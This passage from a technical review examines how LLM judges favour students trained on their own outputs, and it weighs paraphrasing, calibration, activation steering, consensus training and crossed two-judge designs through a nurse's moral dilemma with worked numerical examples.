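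A student trained on the judge's answers already writes like the judge, much as the paraphrased rival does. When the developer compares the student with the generator, the remaining differences are more likely to be differences of opinion, and the judge may prefer the answer that matches its own. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues report more encouraging results. In their experiments, self-preference fell when they gave all answers the same style, and also when they trained two different models on the same data. Their tasks differ from Mahbub and Feng's, so the effect of a common style may depend on how strongly the answers disagree.

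The blind part of Chae and colleagues' experiment also seems to contradict the reversal. Their judges rated selections from a fixed list, so the models differed only in what they chose, not in wording. A simple classifier could still, 50.7% of the time, identify which of the ten models had made a selection. Before any controls, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the average advantage was 0.003 points.

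That average may hide differences between judges. The effect varied a great deal when they let it differ by judge, so some judges may favor their own choices while others mark them down. The task also differs from Mahbub and Feng's, because choosing 20 elements for a story doesn't imply that the other 180 are wrong, whereas choosing option B means rejecting option C. Telling the nurse to report her friend's error is more like choosing an option.

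### Rewriting a student's answers

Li and colleagues ran two tests of rewriting students' answers, and the results seem to conflict. In one test, Qwen3 8B rewrote the answers to remove one feature at a time while keeping the content. The judges then graded the rewritten answers, with Gemini 2.0 replacing the retired Gemini 1.5. The table shows the preference leakage score for each pair of generators.

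| Feature removed | GPT and Gemini | GPT and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Style | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Format | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style, including tone and sentence rhythm, cut the leakage score by about half for the GPT and Gemini pair and by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. The GPT and Llama pair had little leakage to remove. Li and colleagues conclude that wording matters least. This is clear for Llama and Gemini, but rewording removed over a third of the leakage for GPT and Gemini.

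The three features also overlap. For GPT and Gemini, the separate reductions add up to 22.5 percentage points, which is more than the 17.5 points there were to remove. Qwen probably changed some of the style whenever it changed the format or the wording. The developer therefore can't work out from the table how much leakage would remain if she removed all three at once, or how much comes from content.

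In the other test, Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, with GPT-4 as the model whose favoritism they wanted to measure. They calculated an "error bias", which is

$$\frac{\text{judge picks the target, people picked the other}}{\text{people picked the other}} - \frac{\text{judge picks the other, people picked the target}}{\text{people picked the target}},$$

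where the target is the answer that the judge might favor. Suppose people preferred each side in 100 pairs. If the judge wrongly picks the target 40 times and wrongly rejects it 22 times, the error bias is 18. In the terms of Roytburg and colleagues' formula, this is ILSP minus (1 − LSP), without the weights for how often each case occurs. The error bias was 17.8 on the original answers and 18.7 after paraphrasing, so paraphrase didn't help and may have hurt slightly.

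The different measures could explain much of the conflict. The leakage score cancels out any bias that two judges share, so it would fall if rewriting led Gemini to overrate GPT's student as much as GPT does. The score also shrinks if rewriting makes the answers so similar that both judges start choosing at random. Error bias compares the judge's judgments with people's, so agreement with another judge can't lower it.

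The pairs of answers were different too. In the style test, the students were matched, so their answers differed largely in what they had picked up from their generators. The human-labeled pairs come from general collections, where the two models can differ in many other ways, and GPT-4's errors on them may have little to do with style. Li and colleagues write in the main text that one answer in these pairs comes from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, but in the appendix they write that one comes from GPT-4 itself and the other from its student. If the appendix is right, both answers already resembled GPT-4's writing, and a paraphrase had little difference in style to remove.

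The human labels are also a problem because people gave them to the original answers, not the paraphrases. If paraphrasing makes the better answer worse than the other one, a judge that correctly picks the other one will be marked wrong. A rise of 0.9 points is small enough that this could explain it.

The test with human labels is more relevant to the developer, because she wants her judge's verdicts to be right, not merely to match another judge's. The style test is better evidence about what causes leakage. Together, the tests suggest that rewriting removes part of a judge's favoritism toward its student, but they give no evidence that rewriting makes the judge more accurate.

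### One dilemma in one style

Suppose Student A copies the generator's view that the nurse may stay silent because the patient recovered, and Student B corrects it. The developer has an unrelated model rewrite both answers in short, plain sentences. The rewrites keep each student's verdict and weighing of the considerations.

| Student | Original answer | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | "This is such a painful position to be in, and your loyalty does you credit. The patient is well again, and a report could end your friend's career. On balance, I'd let it rest." | The nurse should not report the error. The patient has recovered. A report could end the friend's career. The career matters more, because the harm is over. |
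| B | "Report it. Yes, the patient recovered, and yes, your friend could lose her job. But nobody knows why the dose was wrong, so it could happen again." | The nurse should report the error. The patient has recovered. A report could end the friend's career. Safety matters more, because the error could happen again. |

Paraphrasing removes the soothing tone of Student A's original answer, so a judge that favors that tone can no longer reward it. The rewritten answers have the same structure and nearly the same length, and they mention the same two facts. But A still advises silence and B still advises reporting, so a judge that favors the same advice as the generator can still prefer A.

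The developer could delete the first sentence of each rewritten answer to hide the verdict, but the judge could easily infer it from the last sentence, which says whether the career or safety matters more. If she deleted that sentence too, both answers would read: "The patient has recovered. A report could end the friend's career." The judge could no longer favor either student, but it also couldn't grade their verdicts or how they weighed the considerations, which were the only differences between them.

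Hiding part of the opinion makes sense if the developer only wants to know which considerations each student noticed. She can have someone list them without the verdict and have the judge grade the lists. The judge's views could still affect which considerations it values, but it couldn't reward a list for leading to the verdict it prefers. She would not learn from this whether a student weighs those considerations well.

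### What a paraphrase can add or lose

A paraphrasing model adds its own style, so a judge that paraphrases the answers makes them sound like its own writing, as in Mahbub and Feng's experiment. An unrelated model is safer, but only if it rewrites both answers. If it rewrites only one, the judge compares the paraphraser's prose with the student's and may choose based on style. Mahbub and Feng changed only one answer in each pair, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when both change.

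Paraphrasing both answers can still be unfair to the student. A base model often writes clumsily, and a paraphraser may turn its answer into a clear argument. The comparison would then lose some of the student's real improvement in clarity along with the generator's style. Whether this matters depends on what the developer means by better moral reasoning. She might not care about elegant sentences but might well care whether an answer explains how its reasons support its verdict.

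The more serious risk is that paraphrasing changes the moral content, which often depends on small words. Suppose a student advises the nurse that she "may wait until the test results are back before reporting". A paraphraser could shorten this to "does not have to report the error yet", which drops the condition that ends the delay. It could also change "may" to "should", or recommend consulting a supervisor when the student didn't. If the paraphraser's moral views are similar to the generator's, its mistakes may also tend to bring a dissenting answer closer to the generator's view. The experiments above used reading questions, code and general requests, so they don't show how often this would happen with moral advice.

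With code, Mahbub and Feng could run each rewritten program and discard the 2% that no longer gave the same output. The developer has no such test, but she could have people read a sample of originals beside their paraphrases and mark any change in the verdict, the reasons, the conditions or the degree of confidence. The readers should not know which model wrote each answer. She should also compare how often paraphrasing introduced errors into the student's answers and the base model's, since errors that affect one more than the other would bias the result. If she uses human gold labels, people should judge the rewritten answers as well as the originals.

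A researcher can have the judge grade the answers in their original wording and again after a faithful rewrite. If the student beats the base model on 64% of dilemmas in the original wording and 57% after the rewrite, the 7-point drop suggests that the original result depended partly on style, although some of that style may have been real clarity. The remaining 57% could reflect better reasoning or the student's agreement with its judge, and she couldn't determine which by improving the paraphrase.

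## Correcting the judge and using control students

The developer could change the judge's prompt, scores, internal activations or training instead of paraphrasing the answers. She could also leave the judge unchanged and train a second student to help estimate how much the judge favors its own student.

### Warnings, reasoning and separate questions

The easiest correction is to change the grading prompt. Li and colleagues tried several corrections on the human-labeled pairs they had used to test paraphrasing, and again measured GPT-4's favoritism. An error bias of 0 means the judge wrongly picks the favored side as often as it wrongly rejects it.

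| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| One score adjustment for all questions | 20.7 |
| Separate score adjustments for similar questions | 7.3 |

The warning didn't help. Reasoning removed about an eighth of the bias, a change small enough to be due to chance. In other work, reasoning had inconsistent effects in the substitution tests by Roytburg and colleagues and didn't reduce self-preference in the rubric study by Pombal and colleagues.

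Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges compare answers one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. To measure the bias without human labels, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers on a 10-point scale and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They compared how often a judge picked its own answer from such pairs with a baseline from pairs that didn't include its answers. Judging one quality at a time reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average.

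The scoring cost only \$78, but GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, so many of the "equal" pairs may not be equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three human experts agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs.

None of these prompts gives the judge new moral information. If its own answer is that the nurse may stay silent, it can still reach that verdict through reasoning, and it can still rate an answer that recommends silence as relevant, accurate and logical when it scores each quality separately.

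### Calibration on labeled examples

The largest reduction in the table, from 17.8 to 7.3, came from contextual calibration. The developer would first collect human verdicts on a set of dilemmas that she doesn't use in the final test. By comparing the judge's verdicts with the human ones, she estimates how far the judge leans toward its student on each kind of dilemma. She then subtracts that lean from the judge's later verdicts. In its simplest form, the correction is

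$$\text{corrected log-odds} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \hat b_c,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the student's answer and $\hat b_c$ is the estimated lean on dilemmas of kind $c$.

Suppose the lean is 0.5 on dilemmas about workplace errors. If the judge picks the student's answer to the nurse's dilemma with 60% probability, the correction lowers this to 48% and reverses the verdict. A probability of 80% falls only to 71%, so the verdict stays the same. Calibration therefore reverses only close verdicts and doesn't fix mistakes the judge makes confidently.

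The single adjustment for all questions, which Li and colleagues call auto-calibration, made the bias slightly worse. A judge may overrate its student on some kinds of questions and underrate it on others, and one number can't correct both.

A lower error bias also doesn't mean that the judge is more accurate. Suppose people preferred the student's answer in 100 pairs and the other answer in another 100, and the judge wrongly picks the student 40 times and wrongly rejects it 22 times, for an error bias of 18 percentage points. If calibration changes these counts to 34 and 27, the error bias falls to 7 points, but the judge makes only one fewer mistake, 61 instead of 62. Li and colleagues report only the error bias, so their result shows that the mistakes became more balanced but not whether the judge made fewer of them.

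The developer also needs human verdicts, which she lacked when she chose to use a model as judge. A small set isn't enough, because with 200 labeled pairs, as in this example, an estimated error bias of 18 has a 95% interval from about 5 to 31. Labels are still useful because she can check the student against them directly, and calibration lets her apply what she learned to dilemmas that nobody has labeled.

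Because people supply the labels, calibration can bring in outside moral knowledge. But a correction based on who wrote an answer does little to fix a shared error. Students A and B both learned from the generator, so the developer would subtract the same amount from both, and their order wouldn't change. To help Student B, she would have to estimate the judge's bias toward particular verdicts, such as staying silent about medical errors, which requires labeled dilemmas that the judge gets wrong.

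### Steering the judge's activations

If the developer can run the judge on her own hardware, she can also change its internal activations while it grades. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families supplied the gold labels. The researchers averaged the judge's activations over cases where it voted without bias, subtracted the average over cases where it wrongly voted for itself, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations during grading:

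$$v = \bar h_{\text{unbiased}} - \bar h_{\text{biased}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the judge's activation at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A second version uses a vector learned by gradient descent. The paper also compares steering with DPO training on examples of right and wrong votes. The table shows the share of votes each method reversed, with steering vectors made without author labels.

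| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, learned vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |

Steering reversed nearly all of the judge's undeserved votes for itself, but the averaged vector also reversed most of the deserved ones. That vector seems to have made the judge vote against its own summary whether or not it was better. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the activations, or a nonlinear pattern, which a single vector can't isolate.

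Steering can make a judge less accurate overall. Suppose a judge grades 300 dilemmas and has the better answer on 180 of them. It votes for itself on 162 of those and on 48 of the other 120, so it is right on 234 in total. If the percentages in the table applied to this judge, and it still missed the 18 wins it had already missed, it would be right on about 123 dilemmas with the averaged vector and about 168 with the learned vector. With DPO it would still be right on 234, with fewer undeserved votes for itself but the same number of mistakes overall. A different steering strength might give a better balance.

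The figures need some caution. Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a warning in the prompt, which corrected none of the undeserved votes. They report that it reversed every deserved vote, which is hard to believe and may be an error in the table. They also collected their "biased" votes without the substitution control, so many may have been ordinary mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues, including several members of the same team, later warned that such interventions might target a judge's uncertainty instead of its self-preference.

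Steering is unlikely to correct a shared moral error. The gold labels came from models, and if those models also judge that the nurse may stay silent, they will label a vote for silence as deserved. The vector would then encode the error as good judgment.

### Pulling judges toward a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the scores of ten judges without training on human labels. The judges also supplied the answers, and each judge's votes produced Elo ratings, which come from chess and award more points for beating a stronger opponent. For every comparison, a small neural network received numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It softened the judge's verdict and set how much the comparison changed the ratings. Training pulled each judge's ratings toward the average of all ten.

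Zhang and colleagues tested the network on 100 new prompts with human labels. Without the network, judges' ratings of themselves differed from the ratings other judges gave them by −21% to +56%, and with it the range narrowed to −15% to +4%. Disagreement among judges was bound to fall because the training rewarded agreement. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence. But the rankings covered only ten models, and averaging several judges often improves such a correlation even without correcting for self-preference.

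The network can detect when an answer resembles the judge's own, so it might also discount a student's resemblance to the model that generated its training data. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose models rather than fine-tuned students.

Their method relies on the judges' biases differing enough to partly cancel out. They acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, training toward the consensus may reinforce it. For example, if seven of the ten judges rate it acceptable for the nurse to stay silent, the network will learn to move the other three toward that view. This could make the grades worse than those of the best single judge.

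A panel of unrelated judges needs no such training. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. They also found less self-preference after removing criteria on which the judges disagreed. In moral grading, however, those criteria may include the points on which Student B improves on the generator.

### Judges trained on a teacher's verdicts

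The developer might replace the generator with a smaller judge that she trains herself. If she trains the judge on the generator's verdicts, the judge may learn the generator's preferences along with its skill at grading.

In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B as a judge on verdicts and written feedback from GPT-4. They tested the judge on pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had been prompted to write the worse answer by including errors, omitting information or drifting off topic, and another model had written the better one. A low score on this bias test means the judge often picks GPT-4's flawed answer. The table also gives accuracy on MT-Bench, where people supplied the labels.

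| Training of the Mistral judge | Bias test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-3.5's verdicts and feedback | 26.9% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4's verdicts and feedback | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts and feedback | 36.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4's, corrected with GPT-3.5 | 39.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4's, corrected with Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 71.6% |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts made the judge more accurate in general but worse at rejecting GPT-4's bad answers. The written feedback also contributed to this weakness. When Liu and colleagues kept only the examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict, the judge trained on GPT-4's feedback still scored 18.0%, compared with 23.0% for the one trained on GPT-3.5's. The verdicts were identical, so the difference must come from the feedback, which often praised features typical of GPT-4, such as depth and many citations.

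To correct the training data, Liu and colleagues added a second model as an assistant. They trained another model on verdicts on which GPT-4 and the assistant agreed, and used it to discard examples where the two answers seemed too close in quality. The assistant then listed serious flaws in the remaining answers and rewrote GPT-4's feedback to account for them.

The corrected judges did better on the bias test, but they still picked the flawed GPT-4 answer more than 60% of the time. Those answers were designed to mislead, and even the untrained judge usually chose them. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the score also depended heavily on how strict the filter was. It was 39.1% at the chosen setting, 27.7% with a looser filter and 23.9% with a stricter one.

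With Qwen as the assistant, the correction added only 1.3 points over the judge that learned from Qwen alone, although it improved accuracy on some general tests. The developer may therefore do nearly as well by choosing a different teacher for her judge as by cleaning up the generator's verdicts. Neither approach removes errors that both models make. The filter learns from verdicts on which the teacher and assistant agree, so it may treat their shared mistakes as especially reliable.

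### Two generators, two students and two judges

Instead of trying to correct her judge, the developer can measure how much it favors its student with a crossed design. She has a second, unrelated generator answer the same 30,000 dilemmas and trains a second student on its answers, starting from the same base model. Both generators then score both students on the 300 test dilemmas. Suppose these are the average scores out of 100:

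| | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, which taught student 1 | 82 | 74 |
| Judge 2, which taught student 2 | 76 | 80 |
| Average | 79 | 77 |

Judge 1 puts its student ahead by 8 points, and judge 2 puts its own ahead by 4. To separate favoritism from quality, assume that each score is the sum of the student's quality $q$, the judge's leniency $l$ and a matching bonus $b$ that a judge gives only to its own student. If $s_{jk}$ is judge $j$'s score for student $k$, the bonus is

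$$b = \frac{(s_{11}-s_{21})-(s_{12}-s_{22})}{2} = \frac{(82-76)-(74-80)}{2} = 6.$$

The subtraction cancels the students' quality and the judges' leniency. Each student gets the bonus from only one judge, so each student's average includes half the bonus, or 3 points. The difference between the averages therefore reflects quality, and student 1 is better by 2 points. The developer should also calculate the bonus separately for each dilemma to see how much it varies. With a standard deviation of 30 points across 300 dilemmas, the 95% interval for the average bonus would run from about 3 to 9 points.

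All this assumes that the two judges give equal bonuses. The same four scores would result if judge 1 added 10 points to its own student's score, judge 2 added 2 points to its own student's score, and judge 2 were 4 points more lenient overall. The average bonus would still be 6, but student 2 would be better by 2 points.

Li and colleagues ran a crossed experiment with pairwise comparisons and calculated their preference leakage score from the same kind of disagreement between judges. When they compared the judges with human annotators, Gemini favored its own student more strongly than GPT-4o favored its own, so averaging the judges' verdicts would still leave Gemini's student with an undeserved advantage.

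The developer can relax the assumption by having both judges score the base model, which neither of them taught. If judge 1 gives it 64 and judge 2 gives it 68, judge 2 appears to be 4 points more lenient. The separate bonuses are then 10 and 2, and student 2 is better. This assumes instead that the difference in leniency is the same for the base model as for the students, which could be false if one judge is especially harsh on the base model's clumsy prose. A third student trained on human answers would be a better control, because it would write more like the other two.

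The matching bonus covers opinions as well as style. If only generator 1 treats the nurse's silence as acceptable, it will score student 1 higher for repeating this mistake and judge 2 won't, so the extra score is counted in the bonus. The same happens if generator 1 is the only model to detect a real danger to the patient. Student 1 should score higher for pointing out the danger, but the calculation treats the extra score as favoritism.

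An error that both generators make cancels out when the bonus is calculated but still affects the scores. Suppose both generators give the wrong answer that the nurse may stay silent, both students have learned it, and such mistakes add 5 undeserved points to each of the four scores. Without those points, the scores would be 77 and 69 from judge 1, and 71 and 75 from judge 2. The bonus would still be 6, but the averages would be 74 and 72 instead of 79 and 77. A student that corrected the shared mistakes would lose the 5 points with both judges, and the four scores would not reveal this. To find such errors, the developer needs outside verdicts on a sample of the dilemmas where the two generators agree.
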